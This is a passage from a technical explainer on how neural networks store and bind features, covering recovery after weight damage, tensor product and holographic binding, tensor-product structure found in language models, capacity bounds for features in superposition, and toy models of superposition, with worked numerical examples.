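Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that recovery of this kind occurs in networks with a single layer of weights and no activation function. We can see why with the two inputs from the section on stored associations, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose targets of 1 and −1 require the weights (1, −2). If damage changes the weights to (1.5, −2), the outputs become 1.5 and −0.7. Relearning only the second item with the delta rule moves the weights to (1.32, −2.24). The first output is then 1.32, so its error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.32 without any practice on the first item.

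Relearning an item removes the part of the damage that lies along its input. If the damage is equally likely in every direction and inputs have length 1, this reduces the expected squared error on another item by a fraction c², where c is the overlap between the two items' inputs. Here the reduction is 36%. It is zero when the inputs are orthogonal, so a rotated code in a network like this degrades gracefully but shows no spontaneous recovery. The reduction does not depend on the sign of the overlap or on the targets.

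After some kinds of damage, relearning one item makes the other worse. If the weights had changed to (1, −1.5), the first output would still be 1, and relearning the second item would lower it to 0.76. For two random items in a two-weight network, Stone and Jupp found that relearning one helps the other 68% of the time. They proved that this probability is always above one half, and that it approaches 1 in large networks if the numbers of relearned and unpractised items grow in proportion to the number of weights. On average, the squared error on the unpractised items falls by a fraction equal to the number of relearned items divided by the number of weights, so relearning 50 items removes half of the error in a network with 100 weights, while relearning 90 items removes 9% in a network with 1,000 weights.

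This seems to contradict catastrophic forgetting, but here the error comes from damage rather than from new items. Before the damage, one set of weights gave the right answers for all the items, so correcting an old item tends to move the weights back towards that set. Correcting the error on a new item can move them in any direction. Stone and Jupp proved that learning new items produces less recovery, on average, than relearning old ones.

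Some evidence suggests that the effect occurs in people. Stone and Jupp describe a 2001 experiment in which volunteers learned the letter positions on an unusual keyboard and then partly forgot them. Relearning some positions improved their memory for the rest. Not all other studies of people have found such recovery.

Recovery is easily confused with ordinary generalisation, in which training on some items would have helped with the others even if the network had never learned them. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, separated the two and found recovery without generalisation only in networks with hidden units, where the amount of recovery depended on how far the weights moved back towards their values before the forgetting. Stone and Jupp's proof shows that recovery without generalisation can also happen without hidden units, if there are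 no more items than weights. If there are more items than weights, the relearned items can be enough to determine all the weights, and the improvement on the others is then generalisation.

*Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, an informal re-creation of the 1986 experiment, found a much weaker effect. It trained a network of the same size by ordinary gradient descent, set half the weights to zero and retrained it on 18 of the 20 words. Over 30 runs, the share of correct sememes for the other two words rose from 80.5% to 82.5% on average, and individual runs ranged from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 15. Longer retraining turned the average gain into a loss, and the two words did not recover if the meanings were unrelated. One likely reason for the weak recovery is that the deleted weights stayed at zero during retraining, so half the network could not return to its earlier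 state.

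## Representing several things at the same time

A layer often has to represent several things at once, such as the objects in a scene or the words in a list. The simplest way is to add their patterns, but the sum can be ambiguous if the patterns overlap. Four units are enough to show this:

(1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

(1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

A later layer that receives (1, 1, 1, 1) can't tell which pair produced it. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe, after a 1986 paper by Christoph von der Malsburg. ("Superposition" here just means adding patterns, whether or not anyone can recover them from the sum.)

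The catastrophe occurs because the four patterns are linearly dependent. Two of them add up to the same vector as the other two. If all patterns are linearly independent, only one combination of them produces each sum, even if they overlap, and dual readout vectors can recover each part.

A network can identify linearly independent patterns from their sum only if the activity of its units can add without limit. The patterns (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) are linearly independent, and their pairwise sums are all different. But if units can only be on or off, every pair gives (1, 1, 1). The ghosts in Rosenfeld and Touretzky's symbol memories arise in the same way. Orthogonal patterns of on-off units avoid both problems because they have no active units in common.

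### Which colour goes with which shape

Suppose the four units above stand for red, triangle, square and blue, in that order. The first sum then represents a red triangle and a blue square, and the second represents a red square and a blue triangle. The layer shows which colours and shapes are present, but not which colour goes with which shape. This is the binding problem, which also affected the two dots in the previous section. It arises even though the features have orthogonal patterns, with one unit each, because the patterns for whole objects overlap.

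Giving each combination, such as "red triangle", its own unit solves both problems, because every set of objects then switches on a different set of units. However, the number of units needed is the product of the numbers of options, as in the earlier example of the big yellow Volkswagen. Red triangles and red squares also no longer share any units, so what the network learns about one no longer carries over to the other.

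O'Reilly and Busby, in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, argue that a network can bind features with far fewer units if each unit responds to several combinations. In their example with three colours and three shapes, six units that each represent one feature can't distinguish a red square and green circle from a red circle and green square. Adding one unit that switches on for a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle separates all 18 possible pairs of objects that differ in both colour and shape. This takes seven units, whereas one unit for each combination would take nine. With four colours and four shapes, a single on–off unit of this kind is no longer enough.

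O'Reilly and Busby also trained a network with 200 hidden units to answer questions about two objects on a four-by-four grid, such as what was at a given location or whether one object was above the other. After training on about a quarter of the 62,400 possible inputs, the network answered roughly 95% of questions correctly when familiar objects appeared in new locations. Many of its hidden units responded to combinations of object, location and relationship, while others responded to location or object features alone.

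### Networks that had to remember lists of words

In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) examined which code a network develops when it has to hold several words at once. Their network received a list of up to nine words, one at a time, and then had to reproduce the list in order. Each word switched on three of 30 input units, one for its first consonant, one for its vowel and one for its last consonant. Each position had ten options, so there were 1,000 possible words. The 200 hidden units were connected to each other, so the network could keep earlier words active while new ones arrived.

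Bowers and colleagues trained one network on lists drawn from 30 words and another on lists drawn from 300, until each recalled half of all lists of six familiar words, which is roughly human performance. They also trained networks on the same vocabularies one word at a time. They then presented all 1,000 words one by one and recorded the activity of every hidden unit.

Their measure of selectivity takes a unit's lowest activation for any word that contains a given letter and subtracts its highest activation for any word that doesn't. A score of 1 means the unit is fully on for every word with the letter and fully off for all others. Any score above 0 means a threshold on this unit alone can detect the letter without error.

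| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Units with selectivity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | 0 |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists | 30 | almost none | 0 |
| Lists | 300 | nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 |

Only the network that learned lists from the large vocabulary developed selective units. At a lower threshold of 0.1, it had 33 of them, covering 23 of the 30 letters. In five repetitions, an average of 12.4 units scored above 0.5, again only with lists from the large vocabulary.

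Bowers and colleagues think that the two list networks dealt with ambiguous sums in different ways. With 30 words, a network can resolve a sum into the familiar words most likely to have produced it, but this bias towards familiar words hurts its recall of new ones. With 300 words, too many combinations fit the same sum, so the network has to make its patterns less ambiguous. This would explain why the selective network was the one that could recall lists of new words, even though researchers usually credit distributed codes with generalisation.

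The list network with the large vocabulary also trained for much longer than the others, 15 million trials against 3 million for the small vocabulary. To test whether difficulty alone produces selective units, Bowers and colleagues made the single-word task harder by reducing the hidden layer to 100, 50, 25 and 10 units. The smallest network needed 10 million trials, but no unit in any of these networks scored above 0.5. Networks don't seem to need to remember word order to develop selective units. In the group's earlier *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), networks that had to recall several words in any order also developed units for single letters and words, and had more of them when they had to hold more words at once.

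However, letter units can't be the whole code. The lists "ban, cot" and "bat, con" contain the same letters in the same positions within words, so they would switch on the same letter units. The hidden layer has to record in some other way which letters belong together and which word came first. In the experiment, selective units therefore help with the superposition catastrophe but don't solve the binding problem.

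### Does a selective unit stand for one thing?

Bowers and colleagues tested whether the network depended on its selective units by removing them one at a time. Removing a unit that switched on for a particular letter made the network fail, on average, on 25% of the words with that letter and on almost none of the others. But selectivity was a poor guide to how much a unit mattered. Removing the most selective unit, which scored 0.99 for "i", caused no failures, while removing another "i" unit, which scored only 0.42, made the network fail on every word with an "i". The only selective unit for "x" was also dispensable, so the network must have represented that letter elsewhere too.

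Stewart, Bekolay and Eliasmith (2011), in *Neural representations of compositional structures*, showed how selective responses can arise in a distributed code. In their model, the input to each simulated brain cell depends on the inner product between a vector with 100 entries and the cell's randomly chosen preferred direction. One cell fired only for triangles when they compared a few shapes, but it also fired for "colour" when they compared categories, and it responded to many coloured shapes. So whether a cell looks localist depends on what the experimenter presents. The population represented a vector much less accurately only after they had destroyed the half of its 5,000 cells that responded most selectively to that vector.

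The first of these points applies less to the word-list experiments, because Bowers and colleagues tested every possible word. But they tested the words only one at a time, and a unit that is selective for a letter in single words may respond differently when the layer represents a list.

It's also uncertain how general the effect is. In *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from the same university, Martin (2021) found that increasing the potential for a superposition catastrophe did not increase the number of highly selective units. Martin also found that the category a unit matters most for is rarely the one it is most selective for.

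### Binding by multiplication

Some models avoid the superposition catastrophe by activating only one item at a time. For example, the units for "red" and "triangle" can fire at one moment and those for "blue" and "square" at the next. Tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky developed in the late 1980s, instead keep all items active together but record each item's role.

Take the sentence "cats chase dogs", an example from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Adding the vectors for its three words gives the same result as for "dogs chase cats". A tensor product representation keeps the order in four steps:

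1. Choose a vector f for each item, called a filler, and a vector r for each role, such as "subject" or "object".
2. Multiply every entry of a filler by every entry of its role. The resulting table, frᵀ, is their outer product, and it represents the filler in that role.
3. Add the tables for all the pairs.
4. To find the filler of a role (unbinding), multiply the summed table by a vector u whose inner product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role in use.

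In symbols, the representation is

T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + fₙrₙᵀ

and multiplying it by the right u for role j leaves only fⱼ. This is the same matrix as in Kohonen's linear associator, with roles as inputs and fillers as targets, except that the network now holds it in its activations instead of its weights. The earlier results about interference therefore apply to the overlap between roles.

Leaving out the verb, let "cats" be (1, 2) and "dogs" be (3, 1). If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the tables for the two pairs are

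cats as subject: rows (1, 0) and (2, 0)

dogs as object: rows (0, 3) and (0, 1)

and their sum has rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Multiplying this by (1, 0) gives (1, 2), or "cats", and multiplying it by (0, 1) gives "dogs". For "dogs chase cats", the rows would be (3, 1) and (1, 2). Here is what happens to "cats chase dogs" if the object role changes while the subject role stays at (1, 0):

| Object role | Rows of the summed table | Subject, read with (1, 0) | Subject, read with the dual vector |
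|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) and (2, 1) | (1, 2) = cats | (1, 2) = cats |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8) | (2.8, 2.6) = cats + 0.6 × dogs | (1, 2) = cats |
| (1, 0) | (4, 0) and (3, 0) | (4, 3) = cats + dogs | no such vector exists |

Orthonormal roles can serve as their own unbinding vectors. Roles that overlap but are linearly independent need the dual vectors, which in the second row are (1, −0.75) for the subject and (0, 1.25) for the object. In the last row, the two roles are identical, so the order is lost.

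The same problem arises in a milder form whenever there are more roles than entries in each role vector, because at least one role vector is then a weighted sum of others. No unbinding vector can then work for all fillers. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can still be quite accurate in practice. This is plausible if the fillers come from a known list, because the result only has to be closer to the right filler than to the others.

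Fillers can overlap as much as the task requires. The overlap between two bound pairs is the overlap of their fillers times the overlap of their roles:

overlap of frᵀ and gsᵀ = (f·g)(r·s)

With roles of length 1, "cats as subject" overlaps with "dogs as subject" exactly as much as "cats" overlaps with "dogs", so what the network learns about one can carry over to the other. If the roles are orthogonal, "cats as subject" has no overlap with "cats as object". If the fillers and roles are all one-hot, each outer product is a table with a single 1, so the code with one unit per combination is a special case of the tensor product in which neither fillers nor roles overlap.

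### Fitting the product into a smaller layer

A tensor product needs as many units as the number of entries in the filler vector times the number in the role vector, so binding two 100-entry vectors takes 10,000 units. Nested structures, such as a sentence within a sentence, need even more, because the inner sentence's tensor product becomes a filler in the outer one. Binding that filler to another 100-entry role vector takes a million units.

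Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations avoid this growth by compressing the outer product back to the size of the original vectors. They use circular convolution, in which entry k of the result is the sum of all products xᵢyⱼ for which i + j equals k, counting past the end of the vector back to its start. With three entries numbered from 0, this gives

(x₀y₀ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁, x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₂y₂, x₀y₂ + x₁y₁ + x₂y₀)

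The nine entries of the outer product have been reduced to three sums, so a bound pair is the same size as a single vector and can be added or bound again without enlarging the layer. Stewart and colleagues represent a red square this way, by adding "colour" bound to "red" and "shape" bound to "square".

To unbind a role, we convolve the sum with a copy of the role vector in which the entries after the first are in reverse order. The result is the right filler plus noise. For random vectors of length 1 and a sum of k pairs, the noise is about √k times as long as the filler, so it is larger than the filler whenever the sum holds more than one pair.

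Even so, the filler is often easy to identify, because the noise points in a random direction. In 100 dimensions with k pairs, the inner product of the noise with a given known filler is typically about √k/10. That is 0.14 for two pairs, against about 1 for the correct filler, so a network that picks the best match will usually be right. With 20 pairs, it is 0.45, and mistakes become common if there are many fillers to choose from.

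Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a related method that uses a matrix for each role. The ordered pair (x, y) becomes

Ax + By

where A and B could be two random rotations. If x contains a feature with direction v, the sum contains it along Av, and an inner product with Av approximately recovers it. The layer doesn't grow, but every feature now needs a separate direction for each role, which adds interference. Any linear compression of a tensor product can be written in this form, including circular convolution. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that attention layers do something similar when they add information from other words to a word's vector, although attention also involves nonlinear steps and its matrices need not keep the roles apart.

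### Tensor products in trained networks

Smolensky's proposal was a way to design networks, but trained networks may learn similar codes without being designed to. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested this on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and update a hidden state. Six networks, spanning three designs, learned either to copy or to reverse sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. An encoder compressed each sequence into its final hidden state, and a decoder produced the output from that state alone.

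For each network, Zhang and McCoy trained a separate model to predict the hidden state from a tensor product, with the tokens as fillers and their positions as roles. The outer products had 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, while most of the hidden states had 256, so the model also learned a linear map from one to the other. When they gave the predicted state to the original decoder, it produced the correct output 99.97% of the time on average. The predictions explained an average of 94% of the variance in the hidden states. For one of the reversing networks, the predictions explained only 83% of the variance, but the decoder still made no mistakes, so the unexplained part didn't affect its output.

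The close fit shows that a hidden state is roughly a sum of contributions, one for each token in its position. It doesn't by itself show that the network combines reusable fillers and roles. Each vector had 64 entries and there were far fewer tokens and positions, so the model could assign an unrelated vector to every combination of token and position, as a code with one direction per combination would.

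In a further experiment, Zhang and McCoy removed one token–position combination per position from the model's training data, then tested the model on sequences containing at least one of the removed combinations. The decoder was still right 94% of the time on average, with a range of 82% to 100% across the six networks. The model could only have predicted the missing combinations from what it had learned about the same tokens in other positions and other tokens in the same positions, so this result is better evidence of shared structure than the original fit.

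Zhang and McCoy also tested three language models on sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician." They used 77 occupations and five verbs, with subject, verb and object as roles, and analysed the final layer's activations at the full stop. Tensor products explained 64% of the variance in OLMo-2-13B, 71% in Qwen3-8B and 74% in GPT-OSS-20B. They explained between 90% and 94% in three models designed to produce a single vector for a whole sentence.

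These results leave between 26% and 36% of the variance in the language models unexplained. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this may be because the models weren't trained to summarise the sentence in the full stop's activations. They chose the roles by hand, and every sentence had the same simple structure, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models represent nested clauses or which roles they use in ordinary text.

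Experiments suggest that the structure affects what language models do. Zhang and McCoy gave the three models prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should complete with "actor". Replacing activations with those from the same prompt about a linguist can change the answer to "linguist". When they instead calculated the replacement from the difference between the two bound fillers, the effects across layers and words were almost identical (correlations above 0.999). McCoy and colleagues found similar structure in seven language models. They edited a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" to the other noun's role, and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were clever instead of the doctor.

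Some networks do not seem to bind in this way. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a 2022 study that found little evidence of such mechanisms in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

Even when a tensor product approximates a network's state well, a weighted sum may not be enough to unbind its contents. In one of Zhang and McCoy's reversing networks, a linear readout trained to identify the first token was right only 59% of the time. The network's own nonlinear decoder recovered the whole sequence almost perfectly from the tensor product approximation of the same state.

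## How many features fit in a layer when directions are nearly orthogonal

A tensor product represents a sentence as a sum of vectors, one for each word in its role. Many researchers assume that language models represent features in general as such a sum, from "is in French" to "is about dogs". This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. It describes a layer's activations h as

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

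where zᵢ is the value of feature i for the current text and aᵢ is its feature direction. If the layer has d units, every direction is a list of d numbers, and we want to know how large m, the number of features, can be.

The formula alone sets no limit. A single unit could store any number of on–off features if their directions were 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. An activation of 0.101 would then mean that the first and third features are active. But no weighted sum could pick out the third digit, and a little noise would destroy it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore split the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the formula above. Linear accessibility is the further claim that a weighted sum of the activations can estimate each feature. With readout vector bᵢ, the estimate of feature i is

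bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over every other feature j

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference, as in Kohonen's memory. Inactive features have a value of zero and don't interfere, so the number active at once matters as well as the total number of features.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

At most d directions can be exactly orthogonal in d dimensions, but the number of nearly orthogonal ones can grow exponentially with d. Random directions show this. Suppose a coin flip sets each entry of every direction to +1/√d or −1/√d. The probability that two such directions overlap by more than μ in absolute value is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). Since m directions form fewer than m²/2 pairs, the probability that any pair exceeds μ is below m²e^(−dμ²/2). With 5,000 units and a limit of μ = 0.1, this probability stays below 1% for up to about 27,000 directions. With 10,000 units,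 the limit rises to about 7 billion directions.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 implies the same kind of growth. It shows that a random projection can map m points into a space whose dimension is proportional to log m while roughly preserving all distances between them. One-hot patterns projected this way become nearly orthogonal vectors.

Some overlap is unavoidable once there are more directions than dimensions. For directions of length 1, the Welch bound requires the largest overlap to be at least

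√((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

in size. A related bound requires the squared overlaps, added up over all the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix, to be at least

m(m − d)/d

This follows from the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, which add up to m because the diagonal consists of m ones. At most d of them are nonzero, so the sum of their squares is at least d × (m/d)² = m²/d, with equality when these d are equal. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of all squared entries in the matrix, and the diagonal contributes m to it.

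Five directions in a plane must have a total squared overlap of at least 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. A regular pentagon reaches this minimum. Each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two, and the four squares add up to 1.5. The pentagon's largest overlap, 0.81 in size, is still well above the Welch bound of 0.61. Directions can reach the Welch bound only if all their overlaps are equal in size, which is possible for at most three directions in a plane.

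Low total interference doesn't guarantee a useful arrangement. Four directions in a plane have a minimum total of 4, which we can reach by putting two identical directions on each axis, but then no readout can separate the two features that share a direction. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, make a similar point about large layers. They extend the bound to any choice of readout vectors, as long as each responds to its own feature with a strength of 1. Without this condition, shrinking the readout vectors would make the interference disappear. With the best linear readout, random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum, while forty sets of directions from trained models were between 0.6% and 20% above it. Being close to the minimum is therefore not evidence that training has produced an especially good arrangement.

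### Why sharing needs sparse features and a threshold

If the pentagon's five features vary independently, all the time and with equal variance, the bounds in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) imply that reading each feature along its own direction gives a total squared error of 7.5 times that variance. Ignoring the layer and always guessing each feature's average gives a lower error, 5 times the variance. The best linear readout reduces the error to 3 times the variance, the same as storing two of the features on orthogonal axes and dropping the other three.

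Sharing becomes worthwhile when features are sparse and the readout can suppress small or negative signals. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features on a single axis, pointing in opposite directions:

h = z₁ − z₂

Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The readout uses ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. ReLU(h) estimates the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second. Both estimates are correct unless both features are active. In that case the features cancel out and the readout misses both, but this happens with probability only p².

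If each feature is active 5% of the time, the ReLU readout explains about 95% of its variance. The best linear readout explains exactly half, however sparse the features are, because half of the variance in h always comes from the other feature. The ReLU readout does better than the linear one only if the features are active less than a third of the time. At 5%, sharing the axis gives an average squared error of 0.005, compared with 0.05 if one feature gets the whole axis and the other is treated as absent.

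Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −0.5. Here are the readouts along the three directions for several inputs:

| Feature values | Inner products with the three directions | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
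| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, whatever its strength. Two equally active features are each recovered at half strength, and a feature less than half as strong as the other disappears. A more elaborate decoder could recover both, because each point in the plane corresponds to only one combination of at most two features with positive values. But when all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish this state from one in which nothing is active.

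*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates this with colours, using the three directions for red, green and blue. Adding the same amount of all three doesn't change the pattern, so white has the same pattern as black, and medium salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) has the same pattern as dark red (1/3, 0, 0).

### One linear readout for every input

Garg and colleagues worked out how many units a layer needs if a linear readout has to work for every possible input with at most k active features. Feature values lie between −1 and 1, and every estimate must be within ε of the true value. They proved that a number of units proportional to k² log m is enough, and that the layer needs at least a number proportional to

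(k² / log k) × log(m/k)

where the constants depend on ε. A layer can therefore hold exponentially many features, but increasing the number that are active together is expensive.

The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions, with each direction as its own readout vector. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, the interference from k active features adds up to less than ε. By the estimate for random directions above, a set of m directions with overlaps this small exists if d is at least 4k² ln m / ε².

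The proof of the lower limit has to cover every possible choice of directions and readout vectors. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Write the inner products of all readout vectors with all directions in an m by m table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the rank of the table is at most d.
2. A 2003 theorem by Noga Alon states that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features therefore contains a pair with interference above ε/k.
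3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of linked points, then implies that such pairs are very common. At least one readout vector must receive interference above ε/k from 2k different features.
4. At least k of these interfere with the same sign. An input that activates just those k features pushes the estimate of an absent feature past ε.

Garg and colleagues also proved that the same lower limit applies to on–off features if each readout adds a threshold or a ReLU, provided that k is below √m. The example of two features on one axis is consistent with this, because the ReLU readout was much better than a linear one on average but still failed on the worst input, with both features active.

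More elaborate decoders can do better even in the worst case. In compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that took shape around 2006, a number of units proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. One method, basis pursuit, finds the feature values that would produce the observed activations and have the smallest sum of absolute values. With the three directions at 120 degrees, the activations (1, 0) could come from the first feature at 1 or from the other two at −1 each. The sums are 1 and 2, so basis pursuit correctly selects the first feature.

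With two active features, the method can fail in such a small layer. If the first two features are both 1, it returns the third at −1 instead, unless we rule out negative values. In larger layers, it exactly recovers every input with k active features if every small group of directions is close enough to orthogonal. Suitable random directions meet this condition.

Basis pursuit requires a search, which a single layer of units can't carry out. Several layers might do something similar, since researchers have proved that Transformers can implement iterative methods of this kind. A language model could then use features that a linear readout can't separate.

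### Which vectors have to be orthogonal

The linear associator could recall two overlapping inputs without error when each readout vector was orthogonal to the other input. Garg and colleagues conclude that, in general, a feature's direction must be nearly orthogonal to the readout vectors of other features, but doesn't have to be orthogonal to those features' directions.

They proved that the directions can even be almost parallel. A simplified version of their construction starts with nearly orthogonal directions of length 1, each serving as its own readout vector, and adds two units to the layer. Every feature adds 3 to the first new unit, but every readout vector gives that unit a weight of 0. No feature affects the second new unit, but every readout vector gives it a weight of 3. The inner products between readout vectors and directions stay the same, so the estimates don't change. Yet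 any two directions now have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two readout vectors, while a feature's direction and its own readout vector have a cosine of only 0.1.

Two feature directions may have a large cosine only because they share a component that a linear readout ignores, so a large cosine doesn't show that the readout will confuse the two features.

This freedom depends on the length of the vectors. Garg and colleagues proved that if all directions and readout vectors have length 1 and the estimates are nearly exact, then each feature's direction and readout vector must almost coincide, and different features must have nearly orthogonal directions. Longer readout vectors also amplify noise, as in the linear associator, and in the example above they make the noise variance ten times as large.

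### Typical inputs need fewer units

In the worst case, all k active features shift the same estimate in the same direction. If the overlaps are around 1/√d, where d is the number of units, their total is around k/√d. With random signs, the total is about √(k/d), as in a Hopfield network, so the number of units has to grow only in proportion to k instead of k².

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turned this into a theorem. Choose any set of k active features and then draw the directions at random. Without noise, all m estimates are within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ if d is at least 2k ln(2m/δ) / ε². The table compares the results for a million features, an error of at most 0.5 and, in the second row, a 1% chance of failure:

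| Readout and guarantee | Sufficient number of units | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, for every input | 4k² ln m / ε² | 22,000 | 88,000 |
| Linear, for one set of active features and random directions | 2k ln(2m/δ) / ε² | 1,500 | 3,100 |
| Basis pursuit, for every input | c × k ln(m/k) | 115c | 216c |

In the last row, c is a constant that doesn't depend on k or m. Vompa also ran simulations with up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, using 40,000 trials for each setting. Where failures were rare, the failure rate closely matched an estimate that treats interference as Gaussian noise.

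In Vompa's theorem, new directions are drawn for each set of active features, whereas a trained network uses the same directions for all inputs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* covers this case, assuming that the directions are nearly orthogonal and that each feature is active at random, independently of the others. A ReLU readout then very probably identifies all the active features if their number is well below d/log m. For the worst input, the limit on that number is only about √d.

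One of the paper's examples has 50 features in 25 units, with every overlap equal to 1/7 or −1/7. With k active features, the readout of an absent feature can be as high as k/7, and that of an active feature as low as 1 − (k − 1)/7. A single threshold can always separate active from absent features when k = 3, because these values are 3/7 and 5/7, but not always when k = 4, because both are 4/7. In the paper's illustration, though, six features are active and a threshold of 6/7 separates them from the other 44.

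It is less clear how well these results describe language models, and Vompa calls the theorem's connection to them speculative. Features in text don't occur at random. In Vompa's example, "Christmas" and "December" often appear together. If features like these interfered with the same readout, the error would recur in every text that mentioned both. How close a real network comes to the worst case depends on which overlaps it has learned.

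### Storing features and computing with them

Even if a layer of 10,000 units can hold billions of features, the next layer can't use all of them separately. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer can compute only as many weighted sums as it has units. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how many new features a network can compute when both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition. In one of the two tasks they studied, the network rearranges its input features in a given order. In the other, each output feature is the AND of two input features, so it is active only if both of them are.

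The lower limit on the layer's width comes from counting. There are m! ways to rearrange m features, and a network design that can perform any of them needs a different set of weights for each. Specifying one rearrangement takes log₂(m!) bits, or roughly m log₂ m. A layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, d must be at least proportional to √(m log m). The limit has the same form if the network is allowed to give wrong answers for a fixed share of inputs below one half.

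We can compare this with storage by applying the formulas to at most two active features, an allowed error of 0.5 and a single layer with 8 bits per weight:

| Number of features | Units sufficient to store them | Units necessary to rearrange them in any order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 900 | 1,500 |
| 1 trillion | 1,800 | 2.2 million |

A layer of d units can store a number of features that is exponential in d, but Adler and Shavit's limit on how many it can compute is proportional to d²/log d. Going from a million features to a trillion therefore doubles the units needed for storage, but multiplies those needed for computation by more than a thousand.

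They also constructed networks that come close to this limit. In the simplest case, each input feature is used in only one AND. Each output feature gets a randomly chosen set of units, and each of its two input features adds 1 to every unit in that set when active. A bias of −1 followed by a ReLU leaves these units at 1 if both inputs are active, and at 0 otherwise. The sets for different outputs overlap a little, which causes some interference, but the next step averages over each set and a threshold removes the remaining interference.

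The construction can compute any m ANDs with a number of units proportional to √m log m, using extra steps for inputs that appear in many ANDs. It assumes that at most two input features are active, and the number of units it needs more than doubles with each additional active feature. Later work found the same mechanism in small networks trained by gradient descent.

The counting limit applies to a design that must be able to perform every task in a family, so a single fixed task may need far fewer units. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a one-layer network that computes the AND of every pair of m features. According to Shi and colleagues, this takes about √m units if the inputs are in superposition, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the same number of outputs (about m²/2), Adler and Shavit's limit would be roughly m units. The results are compatible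 because a network that computes every pair doesn't need to record in its weights which pairs to compute.

Shi and colleagues also report that suitable random networks make all these ANDs readable with a weighted sum, even without training. Finding such a feature with a linear readout therefore does not prove that the network has learned to compute it or that later layers use it.

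## Which overlaps trained networks learn, and what they do

The capacity results in the previous section hold for directions that someone picks, often at random. A trained network arrives at its directions by reducing an error, so its overlaps depend on the data and the task. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied this in a network small enough to inspect completely. It receives a list x of n feature values, compresses them into m units, where m is smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct the list:

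h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i, and it also serves as that feature's readout vector. The bias b adds a constant to each readout. In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the average of

I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. With five features of unequal importance and two units, the outcome depended on sparsity:

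| Sparsity | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| None | Orthogonal directions for the two most important features, nothing for the other three |
| 80% | Two pairs of opposite directions for the four most important features, nothing for the fifth |
| 90% | A pentagon of all five |

Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had units, however sparse they were.

As in the previous section, the ReLU makes negative overlap harmless when only one feature is active. In the pentagon, each feature's squared overlaps with the others total 1.5, and the ReLU leaves only the 0.19 that comes from its two neighbours. A negative bias can remove the rest, but it also makes the readout of weaker features too low. With directions of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, the network recovers a feature of strength 1 without interference, but a feature of strength 0.5 gives a readout below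 0.3.

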